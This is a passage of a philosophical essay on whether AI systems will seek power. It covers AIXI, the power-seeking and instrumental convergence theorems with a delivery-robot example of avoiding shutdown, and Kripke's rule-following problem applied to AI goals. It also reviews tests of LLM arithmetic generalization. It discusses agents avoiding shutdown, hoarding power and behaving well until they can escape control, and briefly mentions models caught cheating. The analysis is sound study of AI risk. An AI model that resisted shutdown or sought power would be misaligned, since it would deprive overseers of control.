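AIXI's defenders accept that it treats itself as separate from the world but think a small change might fix this. An AIXI-like robot records the actions it chose and can compare them with what its arms did. If a blow to the arm makes the two differ, the robot can learn that objects in the world affect whether its choices take effect, and begin to avoid such blows. The robot can only learn this way from damage it survives, though it could generalise from small accidents to large ones. Defenders add that people got by for thousands of years while believing their minds were separate from their bodies, and that the usual methods for training language models don't address the problem either.

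### What carries over from AIXI

Some people defend work on AIXI as exploratory engineering, which uses theory to work out what a machine could do before anyone knows how to build it. They think it is useful to know the limit that real systems might approach, even if none reaches it. Critics object that nobody has shown which of AIXI's properties a system with limited computing power would share. Defenders concede part of this, granting for example that AIXI is not a model of a system that improves itself.

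Whether a result about AIXI carries over to finite systems depends on whether its proof needs unlimited computation. The argument about the dogmatic prior doesn't need it. Leike and Hutter note that this argument applies to Bayesian agents in general (those that weight hypotheses and update the weights on evidence), if their environments react to what they do and the starting weights can be chosen freely. The exception is some environments in which no mistake is permanent, provided that the agent also looks further and further ahead. So a finite Bayesian agent can also get stuck in a poor policy. AIXI's ability to find the best plan in an arbitrary environment, by contrast, does depend on unlimited search, so forecasts that assume a future system will have that ability need separate evidence.

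### Useful for almost any goal

AIXI has a fixed goal, to maximise the rewards it receives, and doesn't know its environment. A second group of arguments assumes that we know the environment but not the goal. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that some things are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Steve Omohundro had made similar predictions in 2008, and later writers often grouped these aims under the term "power".

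Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this thesis into mathematics. They work with Markov decision processes, like the delivery robot's corridor, in which the agent collects a reward R(s) for each state s that it visits. They define the power of a state as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward an agent could collect from s onwards, where a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ and γ is between 0 and 1. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction in front converts the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1, into a kind of average reward per step. A state therefore has high power if an optimal agent could do well from there on many different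 goals.

Suppose the delivery robot has finished its shift and stands at a junction. One way leads to a switch that turns it off permanently. The other leads to a hall with two charging bays, A and B, where the robot can choose one and stay forever. Each place has a reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that the robot receives for every step it spends there. A robot that is off receives the same reward forever, which averages ½, so the power of that state is ½. A robot in the hall can choose the better bay, and the higher of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so the power of the hall is 2/3.

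Now suppose that the robot cares about its average reward in the long run, so that the junction and the hall themselves don't matter. It should go wherever the best of the three resting places is. Here are all the ways of giving them rewards of 1, 2 and 3:

| Off | Bay A | Bay B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | go to the hall |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | go to the hall |
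| 1 | 3 | 2 | go to the hall |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | go to the hall |

Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by counting the ways to shuffle a function's rewards among the states. Most reward functions favour an action if, whatever function we start from, at least as many shuffles make the action strictly better than the alternative as make it strictly worse. The proof swaps rewards between states. If a reward function makes being off the best outcome, exchanging the rewards of "off" and bay A gives a function that sends the robot to the hall. Each function that favours the switch is therefore matched by one that favours the hall, and the functions that rank bay B highest are additional ones that favour the hall.

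The share of reward functions that favour staying on grows with the number of places the robot can reach only by doing so. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive allows thousands of patterns of play. The theorem implies that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, including many that have nothing to do with the game's real score. If shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, agents that maximise their long-run average reward will tend to avoid it.

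An action that leads to more power is usually optimal for most reward functions, but not always. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions and the second for two-thirds. Power is an average over reward functions, so a large advantage on a few of them can raise it a lot, but the size of that advantage doesn't affect how many reward functions the action is optimal for.

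### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorems concern optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They expect their main conclusions to generalise but do not prove it. The conclusion can fail for the delivery robot. If the charging bays were four moves from the junction and the off switch were two moves away, a robot that plans three moves ahead would not consider the bays when choosing at the junction. It would turn itself off if that earned any reward, even if it valued the bays much more.

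A 2022 follow-up by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another, and more parameter settings send it towards the larger set of outcomes than away from it. Some imperfect planners meet this condition, but the three-move robot doesn't at the modified junction, because changing the rewards of the distant bays never affects its first step.

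In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the argument to trained agents. Training narrows down the goals an agent might have learned, because the goal must agree with the rewards it received, but many goals usually remain. Suppose the robot trained only in the corridor and never saw the junction. Its training gives no information about the rewards for being off, in bay A or in bay B, so we can rearrange those three rewards in any way and the resulting goal will still fit the training. In four of the six arrangements, the robot goes to the hall when it first reaches the junction. Krakovna and Kramár prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a trained agent of this kind is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

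This is closer to a forecast about a real system, but it still assumes that training gives the agent a goal and that the agent pursues it optimally in the new situation. It also assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit the training data. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and if they favour goals that resemble "do the delivery, then switch off", counting the alternatives will give the wrong answer.

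### From useful to pursued

Bostrom infers that agents will pursue something from the claim that it would be useful to them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow treats these as separate claims. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and might not work. Similarly, an AI system asked to bring a pint of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, since that would only delay the milk.

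Gallow then asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He represents those desires by assigning each possible world a random number. The numbers have the same average for every world, are not skewed towards high or low values, and are independent of one another. In a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. This is consistent with the robot at the junction going to the hall two-thirds of the time, because the hall offers a further choice and the off switch does not.

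He finds three biases when the agent faces further choices or has more than two options. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the random values are normally distributed, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of Σ P(w)², where P(w) is the probability that the act leads to world w. This square root is 1 for an act that leads to one certain world and ½ for an act that might lead to any of four equally likely worlds. The certain act's expected utility is more spread out, so when there are several acts to choose from, it is more likely to be the highest (and also more likely to be the lowest).

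The agent is also biased towards keeping its desires, as Bostrom predicted. Suppose it can either keep them and later choose between a and b, or change them so that it will choose a. It gets the better of two worlds if it keeps them, but a single fixed world if it changes them. As at the junction, when the random values all come from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

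The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow uses a counterexample to show that this differs from a desire to survive. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives roulette, it gets the same offer again. Most of its possible plans begin with roulette, because the safe option leads to no further choices. An agent with random desires that picks a complete plan and sticks to it will therefore very probably play roulette.

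In Gallow's calculations, the agent has random desires about everything, including what it does along the way, whereas the robot in the junction example cares only about where it ends up. Gallow's assumption suits real agents better, because they might dislike a means as well as an end. But neither model predicts what a system trained for a particular task will want. Gallow notes that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task, but sets the point aside for the sake of argument.

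### When power can be compared

Tarsney (*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, 2025) is more sympathetic to Bostrom's thesis. He describes each situation by the lotteries over final outcomes that the agent could bring about from it. He doubts the coherence arguments for expected utility maximisation, so he simply assumes that his agents maximise expected utility. Their utility functions are random, and he assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.

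If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to prefer the first. If the first situation extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is almost certain to prefer it and will accept some risk to reach it. This gives some support to the claim that survival is a convergent goal. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and could get others by acting.

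Most real choices close off some options while opening others, and the results for these choices are weaker. Tarsney also compares situations by whether relabelling the outcomes would make one range of lotteries contain the other, much as the shuffles do at the junction. In some of these cases a random agent is still more likely to choose the larger range, but in others it is equally likely to choose either. He then proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will prefer in every case.

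His proof uses an example with ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/4, leaving each of the rest at 1/12. An agent that likes nine outcomes equally and hates the tenth will choose the first option, because ruling out the tenth guarantees a good result, while the second option would give it an 11/12 chance of one. An agent that cares about only one outcome will choose the second option, because it prefers a 1/4 chance of that outcome to a 1/9 chance. Which option gives an agent more useful power therefore depends on its goals.

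The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better, and almost absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a real chance of such power than of agents in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and can mean giving up a quiet private life. He also notes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever the others suggested, they all have absolute power over the toppings. An agent may therefore seek power without taking it away from people, though it is more likely to take it away when they want different things from the agent.

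### What the count leaves out

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) asks whether these results support the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. To do so, they would have to show that many agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree, not just that many would find it useful or seek some of it. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

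He argues that the theorems don't establish this stronger claim. Avoiding shutdown explains why an agent that already wants to disempower people would be hard to stop, but it doesn't show that an agent would want to disempower them. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Their definition of power also counts an agent as powerful if it is well placed to save whales or benefit humanity if it had those goals.

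Thorstad's most interesting objection is that designers could use the theorem to make the robot safe. Suppose they replace its off state with Dreamland, a network of ten states in which the robot harmlessly counts sheep. It can move between these states but never leave the network. There are now twelve resting places, ten of them in Dreamland, so most shuffles of the rewards send the robot there. If we accept that conclusion, the danger is easy to fix. We could reply that a sensible robot would see no real difference between the ten states, but then we could no longer use the number of states to predict what agents will do.

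The second answer is surely right, and it affects the original theorem too. The vote at the junction depends on how we divide the world into states, just as the parcels the delivery robot seemed to value depended on how we described the outcomes. A defender of the theorem could say that the world outside the off switch contains many differences that goals are likely to depend on, while the differences between one counted sheep and the next are trivial. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about the agent's goals.

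Thorstad also objects that the shuffles have no influence on any particular agent. A robot that assigns 3 to being off and less to the two bays will switch itself off, even though four of the six shuffles would have sent it to the hall. Those shuffles matter only if training could easily have produced one of the robots they describe. Thorstad compares this with helping an old lady across the street. He could instead rob, blackmail or murder her, and most shuffles of his values over these options would favour a crime. But adding another crime to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not pick his values by shuffling.

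This is a strong objection to using the count as a probability. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it, noting that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Krakovna and Kramár's result partly answers it, since it shuffles only the rewards that training left open, but the result also assumes that training does not make some of these rewards more likely than others.

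Thorstad also suggests that capable systems will learn enough about morality to avoid catastrophic goals. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the plan as morally wrong, but it is weaker evidence of what a system would do if given the means to act. The models that METR caught cheating also disavowed cheating when asked.

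## Whether a finite system can have an unbounded disposition

An ideal agent's goal determines its choice in every situation, including situations too large for any real machine to represent. The goal "maximise deliveries", for example, ranks even totals with more digits than the universe has atoms. A real robot can process only some of these cases. If having a goal consists in how the robot would choose, it is hard to see what could make its goal "maximise deliveries" rather than another goal that gives the same choices in every case the robot can process. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised the same problem about addition in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein.

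### Plus and quus

Suppose Jones has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she has made a mistake, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum Jones has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus, and if she meant quus she should have answered 5. Kripke agrees that it is crazy to suggest she meant quus, but if she didn't, some fact about her must make that so. The sceptic lets her appeal to anything in her mind or her past behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reviews the candidate facts that Kripke rejects. For example, Jones might say that she learned a general instruction for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the instruction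 in the same way as "plus".

A more promising answer appeals to her dispositions. Nobody asked Jones for 68 + 57 before today, but if they had, she would have said 125. This rules out the original quus, so Kripke changes the function. His finitude objection runs as follows:

1. Addition gives an answer for every pair of numbers, however large.
2. For some pairs, Jones has no disposition to give the sum, because the numbers are so long that she would die before she had taken them in.
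3. We can define a new quus that agrees with plus for every pair Jones is able to add, and gives 5 for all other pairs.
4. Her dispositions fit the new quus exactly as well as they fit plus.
5. So her dispositions do not make it true that she means plus.

Jones may have infinitely many dispositions, as Guardo (2021) points out in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, but they would still cover only a finite part of the addition function, so the problem is not that she has too few.

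On Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke proposed that we may say Jones means addition by "plus" when her answers agree often enough with those of her community. He rejected the view that nobody means anything by "plus", calling it insane.

Kripke has two other objections to explaining meaning by dispositions, which need different answers. The first concerns error. Suppose Smith regularly forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong, but if his dispositions settle what he means, he means some odd function for which 28 is correct. The second concerns normativity. If Jones means addition, she *should* answer 125 to 68 + 57, but a disposition only concerns what she *would* answer. The finitude objection would still apply if a person never made mistakes or if meaning were not normative.

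The delivery robot that settles for the near parcel raises the problem of error for attributing goals, because its behaviour also fits a preference for whichever parcel is closest. Normativity matters less for goals, since people attribute them to AI systems mainly to explain and predict behaviour. Finitude is a problem even for a robot that plans perfectly within its limits.

### Adding more memory

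Kripke rejects the obvious reply that Jones would give the sum of any two numbers if she had unlimited memory and lived long enough. He says nobody knows this, because if someone stuffed her brain with extra matter, she might go mad or start to follow a quus-like rule. If we stipulate that she would stay sane and carry out her original intention, she would give the sum if she had meant plus, but 5 if she had meant quus. The stipulation therefore helps only if we already know which she meant. *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (Berg, 2025) quotes Kripke's complaint that the conditional "presupposes a prior notion of my having an intention" to mean one function and not another.

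Simon Blackburn tried to show that the extension is harmless. A fragile glass would break in an unlimited number of places, including Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anyone could get it there. Perhaps Jones can have a disposition that reaches as far. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same glass with the same structure, whereas Jones would need, say, a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't mean she now has the potential to become world champion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Jones has no dispositions for these sums, rather than unknown ones.

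Boghossian's reply seems right, and it is also why we can't infer the dispositions of the three-move delivery robot from the behaviour of a five-move one.

### Two goals for one robot

Suppose a robot chooses between delivery plans by comparing how many parcels each would deliver. It keeps each total in a counter with four digits, so the largest total it can process is 9,999. Here are two goals it might have, written as utility functions of the number of deliveries n:

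- maximise deliveries: u(n) = n;
- maximise the last four digits of the total: v(n) = the remainder when n is divided by 10,000.

The functions u and v give the same number for every total up to 9,999, so they rank all the robot's possible plans alike. Offering the robot gambles doesn't distinguish them either, because two utility functions that agree on every outcome also agree on every expected utility. They first differ at 10,000 deliveries, to which one assigns 10,000 and the other zero, and the robot can't represent that total.

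Now an engineer adds a fifth digit to the counter and offers the robot a choice between 9,999 deliveries and 20,000. If the routine that compares totals still reads only the last four digits, it reads 20,000 as 0000 and the robot picks 9,999. If the engineer widens the routine as well, the robot picks 20,000. Both machines are the old robot with more memory. If we say that only the one with the wider routine is faithful to the original, because the robot was trying to maximise deliveries, we assume the goal that the upgrade was supposed to reveal.

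Both goals predict every choice the robot can currently make. The difference between them matters when people expect a system's goal to survive an upgrade that lets it handle larger problems. An engineer who has watched the four-digit robot for years has no evidence, from its choices alone, about what the five-digit version will do with 20,000.

Cases that a robot cannot process differ from cases that nobody has tried. Suppose a third goal counts deliveries up to 5,000 and gives any larger total no value. The four-digit robot can process totals above and below 5,000, so its dispositions already determine whether this goal fits. A tester who doesn't yet know can find out by offering it a choice between 4,000 and 6,000 deliveries. No such test is possible in Kripke's case, because there is no disposition to find evidence of.

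### Machines that fell from the sky

Kripke thought that computers face the same problem as Jones. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) describes Kripke's 1984 lecture in Austria against functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a running program. On this view, a machine might count as multiplying if it runs a program that gives the product of any two inputs. A machine with a fixed amount of storage cannot run such a program, because some products are too large for it. If the functionalist appeals to a Turing machine, which has unlimited storage, Kripke replies that a Turing machine is an abstract program, and that any physical machine running it will sometimes go wrong and eventually break down. The physical machine's outputs will therefore also fit a function that Burgess calls nultiplication, which gives the product for inputs below some N and zero otherwise,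 where N is greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe.

One could say that the machine would give the product if it did not malfunction. Kripke replies that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on which program we take it to be running, and Burgess considers this the most important point in the lecture. A machine that outputs zero for an enormous input could be a broken multiplier or a perfect "nultiplier", for which zero is the correct output. Its physics is the same either way. For a pocket calculator, we can decide between these by asking what its designers intended, but we could not do so if the same object had fallen from the sky.

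Designers' intentions are an awkward basis for attributing goals to trained AI systems, because the designers choose a training process and do not write the rule it produces. If their intentions settled a system's goal, a system that reliably pursued something else would merely count as malfunctioning, which would not help anyone who wanted to know what it was pursuing.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that the standard account of computation needs only a minor addition to escape Kripke's charge of circularity. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, describes Stabler's example of a wire that passes voltage pulses from one end to the other. Physical laws guarantee that under normal operating conditions the number of pulses coming out will equal the number going in, so Stabler says that the wire computes the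 identity function, which returns whatever number it receives.

Ramos-Díaz then supposes that the wire can carry at most ten pulses and gives no output for longer sequences. Its behaviour also fits "quidentity", which returns the same number up to ten and zero after that. He imagines sending the wire to a planet where quidentity is the standard function. The people there consider it an excellent quidentity device, while we call it a limited or faulty identity device. Physics can explain why the wire stops at ten, perhaps by the properties of copper, but not whether stopping was a failure. The philosopher Jeff Buechner, defending Kripke on similar grounds, argues that we can call something a breakdown only if we have already assumed which function the machine computes, and that if it computes a different one, the supposed breakdown may be part of its normal operation.

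This seems to be a good answer to Stabler, though it barely affects predictions. "It passes on any number of pulses up to ten and stops there" is a complete prediction of what the wire will do, and people on both planets can agree on it. Ramos-Díaz goes much further, arguing that human reasoning must go beyond anything physical because people clearly do follow definite mathematical rules. Someone less confident about that premise could say instead that human rule-following is also indefinite for numbers too large for anyone to use.

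### Building a disposition from small steps

In 2020 the philosopher Jared Warren offered an account of addition that does not require a bigger brain. Guardo explains it by starting with small sums, which most people are disposed to answer straight away. Few people can do that with 1,091 + 2,906, but they would reach 3,997 by adding 1 and 6, then 9 and 0, and so on. Warren calls this a complex disposition. Now imagine someone who adds so slowly that they would be dead by the fourteenth step of this sum:

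714,231,723,055,439 + 231,135,230,349,825

They will never produce the answer. But the fourteenth step only requires them to add 1 and 3, and they are certainly disposed to do that correctly. However long the numbers are, each step involves at most two digits and a carry. Warren says they have a *composite* disposition to give the right answer, because they are disposed to carry out each step, and the results of the steps together make up the sum.

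A robot could have a composite disposition too. For example, it could write two delivery totals on separate rolls of paper and compare them by crossing off one digit from each at a time. If one roll runs out first, the other total is larger. If they run out together, the robot compares the digits from the left. Each step is easy, even when the rolls are too long for the robot to finish. A robot that looks up the larger total in a finite table has no such steps to continue. The two robots could make the same choice in every comparison that either can complete, so Warren's account gives investigators a reason to examine how a system reaches its choices.

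The sceptic can still ask why the steps belong to addition, since someone who adds column by column until they die has also carried out the beginning of a procedure that switches to writing 5s after a trillion columns. David Lewis gave what is probably the natural answer in 1983. He said that quadding, unlike adding, means doing something different when the numbers get big, and that nothing in the person amounts to an intention to do that. This answer works only if adding is objectively more natural than quadding. Boghossian objects that the notion of naturalness philosophers use for physical properties does not obviously apply to mathematical functions.

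This difficulty arises with the four-digit counter, where "maximise deliveries" is the simpler goal to state, but "maximise the last four digits" more closely describes what the unmodified comparing routine does.

### Objections to Warren

Warren also needs an account of mistakes, since a person who works through enough steps will get some of them wrong. He counts only dispositions that meet three conditions:

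- They are general, which means that the person gives the answer in the overwhelming majority of the relevant situations.
- They are stable, which means that wrong answers become a vanishing share as the person keeps trying.
- They hold in normal situations, where nothing interferes with the person's thinking. Warren appeals to the conditions in which human minds evolved to say what counts as interference.

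Guardo finds Warren's answer to the finitude objection promising, but objects that Warren never explains why the dispositions it relies on, rather than others, determine what a word means. Jones may be disposed, at the same time, to answer 125 when sober and 5 when she has taken LSD. If Warren says that the sober answers count because they are correct, he assumes that "+" means plus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the related problem that Jones would also give the sum if she meant a quus-like function and kept miscalculating it. It is hard to see how to rule this out for every such function without adding that situations are normal only when Jones means addition.

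Berg constructs a function, "temporal quaddition", that passes the stability test although it is not addition. It matches addition except on attempts whose number is prime (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on), when it follows quus. If Jones always answers 125 to 68 + 57, then by the standard of temporal quaddition she is wrong on every prime-numbered attempt. Primes make up 25 of the first 100 numbers but less than 8% of the first million, and their share keeps falling towards zero. The share of her answers that count as mistakes therefore also falls towards zero, so the stability condition cannot exclude the hypothesis that she means temporal quaddition.

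Berg also doubts that any set of conditions could identify all mistakes. Suppose someone cannot tell elms from beeches and calls both "elms", even when sober and in good light. On Warren's account, the word then means *elm or beech* for this person, even though they would agree that elms and beeches are different trees and that the word applies only to one of them. Warren admits that some errors may occur even under his conditions. Berg replies that if dispositions under those conditions determine what is correct, nothing makes those answers errors.

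In *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, Lane raises the more basic objection that attributing a disposition to respond to "+" assumes we already know which marks and sounds count as the same sign.

Guardo (2023) argues in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge* that even a disposition for every possible sum would not determine whether a person means plus or some other function. He defines a function, grus, that equals x + y in the past and 5 from now on. If people had already answered every addition problem, their answers would fit grus as well as plus. Kripke introduced his argument with unfamiliar numbers but noted in a footnote that it does not really depend on them. One could reply that people are also disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57 from now on. Guardo argues that if the dispositions are not specified in terms of particular times, they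 cannot distinguish the two functions, and that if they are, the reply begs the question against the sceptic.

These are serious problems for a theory of what words mean, but someone who wants a forecast can set most of them aside. If Jones is disposed to answer 125 tomorrow, the forecaster can expect that answer, whether it counts as correct addition or mistaken quaddition. Warren's account of steps remains useful because a system that is disposed to carry out each step correctly will get further if it has more time and paper.

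### Idealisation in science

Other defenders of dispositions say that Kripke demands more of psychology than anyone demands of physics. Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that physicists use the ideal gas laws even though nobody knows what would happen if molecules were perfectly elastic and containers perfectly sealed, as the laws require. By the same reasoning, psychologists may describe Jones as disposed to add, but for the limits on her memory and lifespan, without knowing what would happen to a brain the size of the universe.

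This is a fair reply to Kripke's complaint about ignorance, because a scientific idealisation can be useful even if its ideal conditions are impossible. But it does not answer the other half of the objection, that plus and quus would both serve as the idealisation. A physicist could invent a quus-like gas law that matches the usual one in every achievable experiment, but would reject it as needlessly complicated. Anyone who rejects quus for the same reason is relying on simplicity, as Lewis did.

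Physicists also know roughly where the gas laws stop working. A real gas behaves much like an ideal one at low pressure, but if it gets cold enough it turns into a liquid and the ideal law no longer applies. Similarly, "it maximises deliveries" can be a good description of a robot whose totals stay well below 10,000. But its accuracy in that range is not evidence about what happens above 10,000, and an engineer who wants to predict that needs to know how the counter works.

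### What a cat would do

Defining goals by what a system would do faces obstacles besides finitude. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) discusses a theory on which a system is directed at an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points and adjusts when something gets in its way. A falcon hunting a mouse does both. However, the theory has trouble with failure. If a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse ever appears, its behaviour fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it also fits other goals.

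The natural repair is that the cat's goal is to catch a mouse if and only if it *would* have caught one, persistently, had one appeared. Tugby shows that this fails in the same ways as the simple conditional analysis of dispositions. Suppose that as soon as a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would bring out salmon and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The conditional is then false, although the cat was waiting for a mouse. We could follow Lewis and require the cat to keep the relevant psychological properties for long enough. But an outside influence can also make a system fail without changing it. For example, odd shadows can disorient a bird of prey so that it keeps missing.

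Defining goals by conditionals also gives the cat goals it doesn't have. The cat would have gone after a bowl of cream if someone had put one down, but it was not crouching at the mousehole to get cream. And if we add that the cat would catch the mouse provided nothing prevented it, the definition becomes trivial, because any system reaches any outcome unless something prevents it.

Tugby thinks the difficulties with conditional analyses make it worth considering that being directed at a goal is a real property of some systems, which explains what they would do rather than consisting in it. He does not claim to have ruled out every conditional analysis. Such a property would explain how the cat can have a goal it never achieves, but an observer would still have to study the cat's behaviour and brain to find out which goal it has.

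### Whether tests can show what a model has learned

The philosopher Marcus Arvan applies an argument like Kripke's to language models. A large model could have learned any of a practically endless number of functions. Whatever tests researchers run, endlessly many of these functions will fit the results but differ in untested situations. Under some of these functions, the model behaves well until it has the power to escape human control. Arvan thinks looking inside the model does not solve this, because researchers have to interpret what they find using the same limited range of cases. He concludes that nobody can verify that a model has the goals its designers intended, and that the best we can do is control AI systems as societies control people, with incentives, deterrence and policing.

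Arvan's argument concerns what researchers can know about a model's dispositions, while the finitude objection concerns which dispositions the model can have. A model with fixed weights can read only a limited amount of text at once. If it reads up to 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10^5000 possible inputs. That is finite but far too many to test, and the model has a definite disposition for each one. Whether it would misbehave after gaining power depends on its dispositions for inputs like these, even though researchers may not know what they are.

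If the argument shows that no test can support a prediction about an untested case, it applies to people too. The finite sample of behaviour we have seen from a friend who has always been honest fits both "honest" and "honest until next March", and a brain can presumably learn a vast number of functions too. Arvan accepts the comparison, which is why he recommends treating AI systems as we treat people, with incentives and policing. But these controls also depend on predictions. The evidence that punishment deters people is finite, and it also fits the hypothesis that punishment will stop working next March. If finite evidence can never favour one such hypothesis over another, we have no reason to trust the controls. If it sometimes can, then a test of a language model can also be evidence, and we have to ask how good it is.

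So the argument proves too much if we read it as a proof that testing is useless. It more plausibly shows that the evidence about language models is weaker than the evidence about people. We know a lot about how people generally develop and what tends to change their behaviour, whereas a new model may come from a training process that nobody has used before. People also go on correcting one another. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) observes that a speaker answers to a continuing practice. A model in a test, however, is compared only with a fixed record of past judgements. Developers can narrow this gap by monitoring and correcting models after release, though they may learn of a rare and disastrous failure only when it happens.

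### Turning Kripke's challenge into a test

Barman and colleagues argue that good results on a fixed set of examples, even unfamiliar ones, do not show that a model has learned a rule. They propose testing two abilities that a rule requires, abstraction and recursion. Abstraction means replacing particular values with variables and then applying the result to new values. Recursion means applying a procedure to its own output as many times as necessary. They tested ten open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, so the results do not show what today's strongest systems can do.

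In one set of experiments they trained models to add numbers up to a certain length and then gave them longer ones. Here are some of the results:

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column positions | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

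The last row is for a version that marks which column each digit belongs to. The marking includes no instructions for adding or carrying, but it greatly extends the range over which the model adds correctly. Barman and colleagues conclude that the training examples did not settle how the model would handle longer numbers, and that much depended on its built-in biases. The models failed on sums they could read and answer, so these failures are stronger evidence than anything in Kripke's argument. A model that correctly answers 98.6% of sums of numbers with up to 30 digits, but 2.3% when the numbers are a few digits longer, is not disposed to add 34-digit numbers, and this conclusion doesn't depend on a strange function like Kripke's.

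One test of abstraction used 214 pairs of word problems. In one pair, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to produce the formula (a − b − c)d and then apply that formula to a problem about a laboratory that makes and sells ceramic blanks. When solving the new problems directly, Qwen3-32B scored 91.6% and Qwen3-8B scored 90.2%. When they had to use the formula, their scores fell to 86.9% and 72.0%, and with much larger numbers they fell further, to 43.5% and 30.4%. Even with the right formula, Qwen3-32B often failed on the largest numbers. Of the 191 problems for which it found the formula, it answered 181 correctly with ordinary numbers but only 90 with the largest ones.

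In the recursion test, models received an explicit rule for adding one column at a time and had to write out every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to zero. Some decline is to be expected even from a system that follows the rule, because longer sums give it more chances to make errors. If Qwen3-32B made errors at a constant rate per column, 90% accuracy over five columns would become 0.9⁷, or about 48%, over 35, not far above the actual 39%. The same calculation gives about 25% for Llama, so its fall to zero suggests that something else went wrong.

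Qwen3-32B answered 90 five-digit sums correctly but wrote out the steps correctly for only 24 of them. In the other 66 cases, it got the right answer without carrying out the rule as instructed, so those answers are poor evidence that it would get longer sums right by following the rule. Warren's account requires this kind of evidence, which covers the individual steps as well as the final answer.

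Barman and colleagues criticise earlier tests of particular rules for showing only that a model has mastered another finite set of cases, but their own tests have the same limit. A model that added 35-digit numbers perfectly, with every step written out, could still fail on 36-digit numbers. However, a written procedure that works the same way at every column would be a much better reason to expect success on 36-digit numbers than a list of correct answers, and a tester could check this with a few more sums.

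## What limits on computation do to the ideal

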